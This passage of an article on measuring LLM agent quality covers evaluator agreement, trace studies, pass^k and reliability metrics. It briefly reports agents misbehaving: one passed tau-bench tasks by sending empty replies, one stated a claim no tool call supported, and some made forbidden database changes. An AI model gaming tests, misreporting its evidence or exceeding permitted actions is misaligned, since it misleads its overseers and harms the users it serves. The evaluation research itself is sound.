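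To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 conversations without seeing the automatic verdicts. For each conversation, they judged separately whether the agent handled the task correctly, complied with the policy, and made the right decision about changing the database (its commitment). They settled disagreements in a meeting. The table shows how often each evaluator's pass or fail matched the final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations. The last row gives the result for a rule that passes every conversation.

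| Evaluator | Information it uses | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in score | The correct final database and required actions | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| LLM judge | The conversation and tool calls | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| LLM judge with policy | The same, and the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Trace check | Whether a change was expected and whether one happened | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
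| Always pass | Nothing | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

The built-in score tracked the task and commitment labels fairly well. The trace check did nearly as well on both, although it doesn't examine what the agent changed. The judge was barely better than a rule that passes everything. None of the three tracked policy compliance better than that rule.

The policy result may depend as much on the labels as on the evaluators. The two people's kappa was 0.686 for task and 0.477 for commitment, but only 0.317 for policy. They met, agreed to judge policy by the final outcome and ignore mistakes that the agent had corrected, and relabelled the policy question. Raw agreement rose from 65% to 74%, but kappa slipped to 0.306 because both people now answered "compliant" more often, which raised the agreement expected by chance from about 49% to 63%. Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement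 differently, rose from 0.315 to 0.595 on the same labels. The second round can look useless or very successful depending on which statistic is reported, so it is better to publish the counts too. The new rule also changed the construct, because an agent that breaks the policy and then repairs the damage now counts as compliant.

In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a forbidden change. The judge passed all 11 when given the shortened transcripts used in the main experiment, and 10 when Im gave it the full ones. The trace check caught all 11, but Im's definition of a forbidden change almost guaranteed this. A conversation counted only if the human raters considered the commitment wrong and the agent had made a change that was not in the answer key, which is the kind of change the trace check detects.

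The 53 conversations with any kind of wrong commitment are a fairer test. The built-in score flagged 40 of them and the trace check flagged 24. Most of the ones the trace check missed involved an expected change with the wrong content or timing. The GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged between 6 and 9, depending on whether it had the policy and the full transcript.

A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 34 of the 53 and matched the task labels 73.7% of the time, but still passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. When Im added the policy to its prompt, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the people had judged correct on all three questions. The policy made this judge much stricter without making it more accurate, and hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini. A judge validated with one prompt therefore may not stay accurate when an evaluator adds relevant information to that prompt.

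The exact percentages may not carry over to other settings, because both human raters worked at the same company, one of them designed the study, and a language model played every customer. The built-in score and the trace check also had information from the answer key that the judges lacked, so the comparison doesn't show which method would be best for a company without an answer key.

The study also shows that an evaluator can fail because its input is incomplete. One safeguard used a language model to check each database change before the agent made it, but the model received only the first 800 characters of each tool result. In one retail conversation, the order's status began at character 950. The checker rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. Im found a similar fault in the material for the human raters and fixed it before they started.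 Otherwise, both raters might have missed the same facts and agreed on the wrong labels.

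## What trace studies found behind accuracy scores

Two research teams trained the search agents ASearcher and Search-R1 from the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* reports almost the same F1 score for both across SeekBench's seven question sets, 39.8 for ASearcher and 39.3 for Search-R1. F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Their traces were quite different. ASearcher answered without ever reaching good evidence in 34% of traces, compared with 23% for Search-R1. Search-R1 reached good evidence but never answered in 19% of traces, compared with 4% for ASearcher.

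These results come from the 2025 preprint. The published abstract of *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* gives no scores, but it confirms that the agents were tuned on Qwen2.5-7B and still highlights Search-R1's skill at synthesising information.

### A different habit or a different threshold

The last column of this table adds up the two kinds of mistake:

| Agent | F1 | Overconfident | Overcautious | Either mistake |
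|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 34.3% | 4.4% | 38.7% |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 22.6% | 18.7% | 41.3% |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 40.6% | 4.7% | 45.3% |
| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 36.0 | 51.1% | 2.4% | 53.5% |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 46.1% | 4.8% | 50.9% |
| Untrained | 33.5 | 63.1% | 3.0% | 66.1% |

The totals closely track the F1 scores, so they add little information beyond accuracy. The split between the two kinds of mistake adds more. ASearcher and Search-R1 make about the same number of mistakes, but Search-R1 makes fewer of one kind and more of the other. We would expect this pattern if the two agents judged evidence equally well but Search-R1 had a higher threshold for answering. The difference matters to a company choosing between them, but it isn't evidence that either agent is better at recognizing when it has enough information to answer.

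The overconfidence rate also depends on how well an agent searches. Suppose two agents always answer, regardless of the quality of their evidence. If one reaches good evidence on 40% of questions and the other on 70%, their overconfidence rates will be 60% and 30%, even though their judgement is equally poor. The fall from 63% for the untrained model to 34% for ASearcher could therefore come from better searching, better judgement or both. An evaluator could separate the two by measuring how often each agent answers in traces that never reached good evidence.

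### Why Search-R1 scores 0.08 for groundedness

Search-R1 had a far lower groundedness index than the untrained model with examples in its prompt. But for the steps where an agent synthesises information, Search-R1 scored 0.63, compared with 0.56 for ASearcher.

Search-R1 can only average 0.08 if it rarely writes synthesis steps. Even if all its other steps scored zero, synthesis could make up only about 13% of its reasoning (0.08 / 0.63). This is a rough limit, because SeekBench averages within each trace first. The other steps are mostly plans and assessments of what the agent knows. Search-R1 scored 0.15 and 0.12 on these even with good evidence, and the judge is instructed to fail any step that makes no factual claim. So the safest reading of 0.08 is that Search-R1 seldom writes down what it found, though it is usually accurate when it does.

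The other trained agents were less extreme. When the evidence was good, the untrained model grounded about 64% of its steps, compared with 55% for ASearcher and roughly half for ReSearch and DeepResearcher. The trained agents may reason worse, but a change in how they write would also produce this gap.

SeekBench's own example of a correct answer with unsound reasoning shows how hard these labels are to get right. The agent, ReSearch, had to say who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. It found a passage saying that the comedian Jack Dee won the first series in 2001, wrote that it needed to clarify which series was meant, searched again and answered "Jack Dee". The preprint counts the answer as correct and criticises the agent for ignoring conclusive evidence. But Channel 5 only began showing the programme in 2011, when Paddy Doherty won. The agent was right to question which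 series was meant, and its mistake was to answer without resolving this.

### Answering from another agent's evidence

In another experiment, SeekBench's developers gave each trained agent the traces of the other agents and asked it to answer without searching. They report the change in F1 relative to the agent that did the searching. Adding those changes to the original scores gives:

| Who searched | F1 when the same agent answered | F1 when other trained agents answered |
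|---|---|---|
| ASearcher | 39.8 | 39.7 to 40.0 |
| Search-R1 | 39.3 | 38.7 to 39.7 |
| ReSearch | 38.3 | 37.9 to 40.0 |
| Untrained, with examples | 36.0 | 37.1 to 37.9 |
| DeepResearcher | 36.0 | 35.3 to 36.4 |
| Untrained | 33.5 | 34.4 to 37.0 |

The score depends more on which agent searched than on which agent answered. The clearest case is DeepResearcher, which scores 36.0 when it answers from its own searches and 40.0 when it answers from ASearcher's, so it seems to read evidence about as well as the other agents but is worse at finding it.

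In the last row, other agents using the untrained model's evidence scored an average of 2.4 points higher than the untrained model itself. Because the other agents did the answering, the gain suggests that the untrained model found more than it managed to use. The preprint instead suggests that accuracy underestimates the untrained model's reasoning. The evidence wasn't especially good, though. Search-R1, the best of the four agents at this task, scored 37.0 with it and 39.3 with the evidence it had found itself.

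The answering agent also received the searching agent's written reasoning, which is a serious complication. If that reasoning stated a conclusion, the answering agent could copy it, and the scores would depend on the searching agent even if the answering agent never checked the evidence. Repeating the experiment and giving the answering agent only the retrieved pages would fix this.

### Whether these are three separate competencies

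The swap is the best evidence that finding evidence and answering from it are different skills. The evidence that calibration is a third skill is weaker, because calibration rates depend on search quality and willingness to answer as well as the ability to judge evidence. Search-R1 has the lowest groundedness but also the lowest rate of overconfident answers. At face value, these scores clearly separate groundedness from calibration, but the rule about plans could produce much of that contrast.

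Trained agents were much more accurate with good evidence than without it, but one general ability could explain that as well as three separate competencies could. Even with good evidence, they were right only 31.6% of the time, which suggests that they often misread it, that the judge rated some evidence sufficient when it wasn't, or both.

With six agents built on one small model, there is little hope of settling this by looking at which scores rise and fall together.

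### Drawing an investigation as a graph

Search agents mostly look up facts already written down. Scientific agents have to propose and test explanations, which gives them more ways to misuse evidence. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight scientific domains. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, had a fairly clear procedure. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions were in a solution or how a set of resistors was connected.

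They used three models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B) with two simple scaffolds. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool requests in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it requests tools through a separate interface. They analysed reasoning only in a sample of the ReAct traces, because these contain explicit reasoning steps.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the sample in two passes. It first marked each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement and commitment, and then drew links between them. A commitment is an answer that the agent sticks to without full support. Here is how an invented trace about an unknown solution might look:

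| What happens | Label | Link |
|---|---|---|
| "This is probably silver." | Hypothesis 1 | |
| The agent adds hydrochloric acid | Test 1 | Hypothesis 1 is tested by test 1 |
| A white solid forms | Evidence 1 | Test 1 produces evidence 1 |
| "Lead would do that too." | Judgement | Evidence 1 informs the judgement |
| The agent heats the mixture | Test 2 | The judgement leads to test 2 |
| The solid dissolves | Evidence 2 | Evidence 2 contradicts hypothesis 1 |
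| "It must be lead." | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 1 updates to hypothesis 2 |

A program then searches each graph for patterns. This graph contains a belief revision after refutation. If the agent had ignored the dissolving solid and answered "silver", evidence 2 would have had no link to anything later, and the program would have recorded "evidence non-uptake".

The table shows the share of traces that contain each pattern:

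| Pattern | Overall | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence not taken up | 68% | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| A hypothesis left untested | 53% | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No belief ever revised | 71% | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Belief revised after refutation | 26% | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% | 13% | 2% | 6% |

The appendix reports some of these figures inconsistently. For revision after refutation, its text gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o, but its table gives 41% and 21%. The table fits the overall figure of 26%, and the text mentions only two annotated models, so the text may describe an earlier round of analysis.

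Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from these patterns and the performance results that current agents can carry out scientific workflows but don't reason scientifically, and that better scaffolds alone won't change this.

### What "ignored in 68% of traces" means

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on most of the tasks but also had the highest rate of ignored evidence. Either ignoring evidence does little harm, or the pattern measures something else.

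Part of the answer is that one unused result is enough for a trace to count. Suppose an agent uses 95% of the results it gets, and each trace contains 22 results. If these are independent, the chance that it leaves at least one unused is

1 − 0.95²² = 68%

The headline figure could describe agents that ignore most of their evidence or very little of it. It also counts against agents that gather more evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls, which may explain its high rate.

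Agents also don't need to use every tool result. The annotation rules label all of them as evidence, even a message that a file was saved. This would help to explain why the rate was highest (82%) in the domains with a clear procedure, where agents performed best, and lowest (60%) where they had to test hypotheses.

The 26% for revision has a different problem, which is that an agent whose first hypothesis is correct has nothing to revise. The useful figure is how often agents revise a hypothesis when the evidence contradicts it. We can estimate this roughly for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which revised a belief in 41% of its traces and left a contradiction unresolved in 23%. If those two groups include every trace in which evidence contradicted a hypothesis, the model revised a belief in at least 64% of such traces (41 out of 64). The equivalent for GPT-4o is 47%. Both rates are poor for a scientist,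 but much higher than 26%.

### Using evidence without writing it down

A search result can also affect an agent's next search even if the agent never mentions it, because a language model produces each new step from everything in its input. The annotator had instructions not to infer hidden thoughts and to leave out any link it was unsure about. This is a sensible way to avoid crediting the agent with reasoning it didn't do, but here a missing link counts as bad reasoning.

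The linking rules make the problem worse because evidence can be linked to a hypothesis, a judgement or a commitment, but not directly to the next test or the final answer. If an agent answered the Opera House question correctly after two useful searches but wrote no interpretation of the results, the graph would show two pieces of unused evidence. This wouldn't change if the agent also wrote "The page says Utzon studied in Copenhagen", because literal repetition doesn't count as a judgement.

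The checks on the annotator don't rule this out. Three experts reviewed its labels and links in 25 traces, agreeing with it 95.7% of the time and with one another 92.6%. But they apparently judged only the links it had drawn, so their agreement is weak evidence about the links it left out. They also disagreed about which links were wrong. One expert rejected about 56 of 433, another only one, and Cohen's kappa between the experts was 0.067 overall. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer a version of kappa that assumes 50% agreement by chance, which gives 0.853. A low Cohen's kappa is expected when nearly every label is marked correct, but the higher figure doesn't show that the experts could agree on errors.

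Claude Sonnet 4.5, which labelled the traces, was also one of the models tested. Its labels show no obvious bias towards its own traces, which had the highest rate of ignored evidence. It could still interpret its own style differently from other models' styles, and labelling a subset of traces with an unrelated model would test this.

Silent use can't explain every case, though. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared a proposed molecule's predicted spectrum with the measured one, wrote that the molecule couldn't be an isopropyl ester, and then submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer. In another, it obtained a list of 20 candidate molecules that included the correct one, but guessed structures without consulting the list. Experts who labelled a separate set of 773 traces by hand recorded 1,465 cases of agents repeating tool calls without incorporating new information. Only one expert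 labelled each trace, so we don't know how reliable that count is, but it doesn't depend on Claude's annotations.

The failures are real, but 68% is not a good estimate of how common they are. Having agents write more wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because they can claim support they don't have. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that correctly identified a history essay and reported, as part of its case, that a scholar had given seven talks on the Siege of Leningrad. No tool call in the trace could have established this. According to *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026), agents can notice that evidence is gone and still keep their original answer.

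A better graph would record how evidence affects the next action. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for search agents by linking two searches when something found in the first appears to have shaped the second. For example, it would link a search for "Jørn Utzon biography" to the earlier search that found his name. It treats names or facts with no visible source as prior knowledge.

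They applied this to 1,350 traces from five agents and scored each trace on whether the evidence formed a suitable path to the answer, whether that path covered the question's requirements, and how far it relied on prior knowledge. When they compared a correct and an incorrect trace from the same agent, the correct one scored higher about 85% of the time, though question difficulty could again explain part of this. An LLM judge reading the raw trace did worse. Among the exceptions, some correct answers scored badly because the agent had relied on unverified knowledge that happened to be right, and some wrong answers had a coherent chain of evidence about the wrong target.

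### How much depends on the model

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* reports in its abstract that the base model accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in performance and the scaffold for 1.5%. The main text attributes the same 41.4% to reasoning ability, which the researchers estimated from separate test questions using item response theory, a way of inferring ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty. These claims differ because a base model also contributes knowledge. The appendix gives 45.2% for knowledge and reasoning together, with an interval from 41.4% to 48.8%. The safest conclusion is that the choice of base model explained somewhat over 40% of the variance that the statistical model could account for.

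The 1.5% for scaffolds is easier to misread. It comes from comparing two very similar loops, and the statistical model assumes that switching between them has the same effect for every language model. The actual success rates on the easiest version of four tasks look quite different:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5: ReAct | Claude Sonnet 4.5: tool calling | GPT-OSS-120B: ReAct | GPT-OSS-120B: tool calling |
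|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building a surface for catalysis | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Predicting material properties | 73% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Planning a chemical synthesis | 85% | 88% | 5% | 78% |
| Molecular simulation | 53% | 80% | 7% | 60% |

GPT-OSS-120B could complete every attempt or none, depending on the scaffold. Formatting errors are a likely reason, since 41% of its traces contained malformed responses, such as missing tags in ReAct. These errors also affect the reasoning results, because the researchers annotated only ReAct traces. The model's low rate of ignored evidence may be partly due to runs that failed before it had gathered much evidence.

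Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the beginning of an earlier run. On the harder tasks, one or two steps from a successful run didn't help, but nearly complete successful runs did. Nearly complete failed runs reduced success to 12% or less on two of these tasks. The agents may have been unable to abandon the earlier reasoning, although replaying failed steps in the ion task also used up some of the limited sample. These results are success rates, so they don't show whether the agents' reasoning patterns changed.

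More elaborate scaffolds might do better. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore Before Committing*, found that search agents often follow one direction before gathering enough evidence to compare it with others. Their scaffold investigates several hypotheses separately and compares the evidence before the agent commits to one. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on one benchmark from 46.7 to 60.0. The higher score shows that the model's answers improved, but new traces would be needed to show that it also weighed evidence better.

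### Whether newer agents still do this

In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, could diagnose and treat simulated organisms. Each organism had 20 invented genes and a hidden fault, such as one gene stuck at high activity. The agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe three traits, and then had to name the fault and propose a way to restore the healthy traits. The researchers could simulate every possible fault, so they knew which experiments would distinguish the true cause from other plausible ones, which avoids much of the ambiguity about what counts as ignored evidence.

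Agents were much better at fixing organisms than at diagnosing their faults. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but correctly diagnosed only 55% of them. An agent can compensate for a fault by changing a gene further down the chain, without finding out what the fault is.

The agents usually had relevant evidence. In sessions where other causes initially fitted but could be ruled out by experiment, agents ran at least one distinguishing experiment 91% of the time. Only 30% of the sessions with such an experiment ended in the right diagnosis. In one session, three experiments in a row counted against a gene the agent suspected, but 14 experiments later the agent still blamed that gene.

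The 30% somewhat overstates the failure to use evidence, because an experiment counted if it separated the true fault from any one alternative. An agent could rule out that alternative and still have others to consider. To find out more, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experimental records, nearly all from Claude Opus 4.6, with different amounts of help:

| What the model received | Accuracy across the seven models |
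|---|---|
| The record, two possible causes and what each predicts for every experiment | 88% to 100% |
| The record and the two causes | 51% to 74% |
| The record only | 37% to 77% |

When given what each possible cause predicted, the models could find the decisive result among about 22 experiments and draw the right conclusion from it. They struggled to work out those predictions themselves. An annotator reading their original traces might well have written "evidence ignored", but telling such an agent to pay more attention to its results probably wouldn't help much. Asking it to write down what each possible cause predicts before every experiment might help, if it could get the predictions right.

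The pattern persists in these newer models, though its size varies a lot. Going by the reported rates, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed about 53% of all 60 organisms, Claude Sonnet 4.6 40%, GPT-5.1 15% and GPT-4o 7%. GPT-4.1 diagnosed 28%, more than the newer GPT-5.1, so newer models aren't always better at this. All five are older than models such as Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which could have improved further.

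## Measuring consistency across repeated runs

Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed about half of the simulated organisms. It might diagnose the same half every time, or it might have an even chance with each organism on every attempt. A single run per organism would give about 50% in either case. Running the agent several times on each organism would show which is true.

### Two agents that average 60%

In an invented example, a steady agent always solves the same 60 of 100 tasks and always fails the other 40. A variable agent has a 60% chance of solving each task on every run. Two statistics tell them apart. Pass^k, which τ-bench's developers introduced, is the chance that *k* independent runs of a task all succeed. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of them does. If *p* is the agent's success rate on a task, then for that task

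pass^k = *p*ᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The figure for a whole benchmark is the average over its tasks.

| | Average success | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Variable agent | 60% | 0.6⁵, or about 8% | 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can make five attempts and keep whichever one works, while pass^k suits an airline that gets the same request from many customers and must handle it correctly every time.

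The difference in pass^k only applies to repeats of the same task. If five customers each ask a different, randomly chosen question, either agent has about an 8% chance of answering all five correctly. The steady agent is still easier to work with, because a company can find the 40 tasks it fails and send them to a person.

A high pass^k is also weak evidence about how the agent succeeded. The agent that sent empty replies to τ-bench's airline customers would pass the same 38% of tasks on every run, so its pass^5 would also be 38%. Memorised answers also tend to recur across runs. To measure consistent use of evidence, an evaluator has to apply pass^k to an indicator of evidence use instead of the answer. An agent that answers "Copenhagen" in all five runs but opens the biography in only three would fail this measure despite its consistent answers.

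### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

An evaluator doesn't know *p*, and using the observed success rate in its place overestimates pass^k on average, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, its observed success rate will be 0% a quarter of the time, 50% half the time and 100% a quarter of the time. The squares of those rates average 37.5%.

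The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With *c* successes in *n* runs, that is

pass^k ≈ C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. In the example, the estimate is 1 when both runs succeed and 0 otherwise, which averages 25%.

The evaluator also has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging. Raising the steady agent's overall 60% to the fifth power would give a pass^5 of 8% instead of 60%. More generally, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that when success rates vary with something like task difficulty, pass^k is at least as high as the overall average raised to the power *k*.

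Real agents fall between the two extremes. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim:

| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points on average success but by 30 points on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 is closer to the steady agent than to an agent with a 66.5% chance on every task, which would have a pass^20 of only about 0.03%. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once, so its low pass^20 is mostly due to tasks it can solve but doesn't solve every time.

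Twenty successes in a row is a demanding standard. An agent that solved each task 98% of the time would have a pass^20 of 67%, so *k* should reflect how serious an occasional failure is.

### Four parts of agent reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeated success as one part of reliability. They looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power assess systems, and found four recurring concerns: whether a system behaves the same way each time (consistency), copes with changed conditions (robustness), signals when it is likely to fail (predictability) and avoids severe harm when it does fail (safety). They separate the four because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. For example, an agent that gives the same wrong refund every time and reports that it is certain is consistent but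 scores badly on predictability.

They define twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. In the table, *p* is again the success rate on a task, *c* is now the agent's stated confidence, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

| Part | What the metric covers | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes | Average of (2*p* − 1)² over tasks |
| | Kinds of action | 1 − average Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of difference) between two runs' action frequencies |
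| | Order of actions | 1 − average number of edits that turn one run's actions into another's, divided by the length of the longer run |
| | Resources | e^(−*v*), where *v* is the average of standard deviation / mean for cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions (three metrics) | Accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate, across groups of tasks with similar confidence |
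| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence |
| | Brier score, which combines both | 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)² |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no rule violation |
| | Harm | 1 − average severity of the worst violation, among tasks that have one |

Calibration here concerns the agent's stated confidence, unlike SeekBench's measure of whether an agent answers when its evidence is sufficient.

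The consistency score averages consistency in outcomes, actions and resources, with the two action metrics sharing one third of the weight. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score alone. Overall reliability is the average of these three scores. Safety is scored separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the chance of a violation and its expected severity.

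### How far reliability rose with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each model five times on 165 GAIA questions, which test web browsing, file handling and reasoning, and on the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors.

Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably and newer models broke fewer rules, but outcome consistency stayed low. Many models also did worse when given reworded instructions, even though most handled tool faults well.

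The overall score may hide some progress because most models already score close to 1 on two of the three robustness metrics, which leaves robustness little room to rise. If robustness stayed flat, consistency and predictability would each have to rise by 0.15 to lift the overall score by 0.10. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but reasoning models don't offer that setting, so those models' runs had an extra source of variation.

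Some inconsistency is harmless. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) instead found that the sequence of tools was fairly stable (0.87) and that details such as search queries were less stable (0.69). Neither kind of variation matters much if a search agent still finds the same biography. Rabanser and colleagues let evaluators leave out the action metrics for this sort of reason.

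### Whether the metrics are independent of accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but this isn't true mathematically of outcome consistency. The average of a set of squares is never less than the square of the average. An agent with overall accuracy *a* must therefore have an outcome consistency of at least (2*a* − 1)²:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
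|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1 |

They accept that a perfect agent is trivially consistent, and reply that current agents are far from perfect. But a success rate of 90% already limits how inconsistent an agent can be, and a very low success rate limits it just as much. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% can become less consistent just because it sometimes solves tasks that it used to fail every time.

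This offers another explanation for their finding that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a task. However, a small model that fails nearly everything will also get a high consistency score. They give a similar explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder questions.

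Accuracy also affects the Brier score. Suppose an agent can't tell which tasks it will fail and always states its overall accuracy, *a*, as its confidence. Its score is 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.75 at 50% accuracy and 0.91 at 90%. It would look more predictable as it got more accurate, even though its confidence still wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to check.

Using only five runs adds a smaller distortion. The variable agent's true outcome consistency is 0.04, but its expected score from five runs is 0.23, because chance makes the agent look more consistent on some tasks than it is.

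The metrics still add information beyond accuracy, because the steady and variable agents have the same accuracy but true outcome consistencies of 1 and 0.04. But to find out how much consistency has really changed, the researchers would need to compare each model's consistency with the minimum that its accuracy allows.

### One construct or several

Reliability does not seem to be a single attribute, because its parts do not always improve together across agents. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, while consistency often got worse. The two parts of predictability also changed differently. On GAIA, recent models were better calibrated but no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some were worse.

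This suggests several constructs, although the formulas' links with accuracy could produce some of the pattern. The researchers did not run a factor analysis, which would test how many underlying attributes the scores reflect, and fifteen models from three companies would be too few for a convincing one. They leave open how the four parts relate to each other. For now, the overall score is best read as an index whose weights someone chose, and a company should look at the parts that matter for its own use.

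Engineers usually define reliability more narrowly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues consider failure and operating conditions too poorly defined for agents in general, so they offer their metrics as a working substitute.

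A narrower claim can meet the engineering standard. A company could define failure as giving an answer that the current manual doesn't support, and the conditions as the questions customers send in a month. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer from unsound reasoning as a failure, and declining to answer for lack of support as a success. Scoring answers this way comes much closer to measuring reliable use of evidence than counting correct answers does.

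### Separating level, task and run

With several agents, a shared set of tasks and repeated runs, an evaluator can split each score into parts:

score = overall average + agent + task + agent × task + run

The agent term is the agent's general level, and the task term is how easy the task is for the agents overall. The interaction, agent × task, is how much better or worse this agent does on this task than those two terms predict. The run term is whatever changes between repeats. The variances of these terms are called variance components.

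The interaction between agent and task is easy to miss. Suppose one agent always solves only tasks 1 to 60 and another always solves only tasks 41 to 100. Both solve 60 tasks on every run, but they have only 20 of those tasks in common.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured two of the components for search agents. They ran each agent 64 times on 50 questions from FRAMES, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents. They then calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the total variance that lies between questions:

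ICC = between-question variance / (between-question variance + run-to-run variance)

| Agent | Accuracy | Between questions | Between runs (derived from the ICC) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with search | 77.3% | 0.088 | 0.089 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o with search | 63.5% | 0.174 | 0.063 | 0.74 |

GPT-5 was more accurate but varied more from run to run. Some of that variation may come from timeouts rather than its reasoning, because runs longer than two minutes counted as wrong. The analysis also covers each agent separately, so the between-question variance combines the task effect with the agent-by-task interaction.

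Mustahsan and colleagues argue that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the ICC also rises. That rule would reject some clear improvements. An agent that solves half its tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time has an ICC of 0.64. If its developer raises the success rate on the weaker half to 90%, accuracy goes from 50% to 90% and pass^5 from 30% to 59%. The run-to-run variance stays at 0.09, but the ICC falls to zero because the tasks no longer differ in success rate. Reporting the run-to-run variance itself is safer.

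### A precise score for an inconsistent agent

A measure is reliable if its scores are stable, but an agent that behaves inconsistently can still produce stable scores. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent based on GLM-5.1 went through the same evaluation five times. Its overall score averaged 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. But its results varied on 16 of the 32 test items, and these changes largely cancelled out in the overall score. Of the other 16 items, it passed 15 every time and failed one every time.

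Repeated runs can also make a score look more precise than it is. For *M* tasks with *N* runs each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of an agent's average score as

(between-task variance) / *M* + (run-to-run variance) / (*M* × *N*)

More runs per question shrink only the second term. Applied to GPT-5's results on FRAMES, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points for 50 questions with one run each, and ±8 points with 64 runs each. Spreading the same 3,200 runs over 800 questions, at four runs each, would narrow it to about ±2 points. Measuring consistency requires repeated runs, but adding questions is usually a better way to estimate the agent's general level.

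Adding more tasks to a benchmark can't remove every kind of uncertainty. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably nine agent benchmarks rank the systems they test. A reliability of 1 would mean that the ranking contains no error. Reliability ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but from 0.15 to 0.84 for the underlying models, because some models benefit more than others from a particular scaffold. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.10.

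Those figures are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. They also depend on which agents are compared. If all the agents were about equally good, the reliability of the ranking would be low even if each agent behaved identically on every run. Because the data contained few repeated runs, a ranking reliability of 0.99 is compatible with agents that often succeed on one run and fail on the next.

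## Changing the evidence to see whether the answer follows

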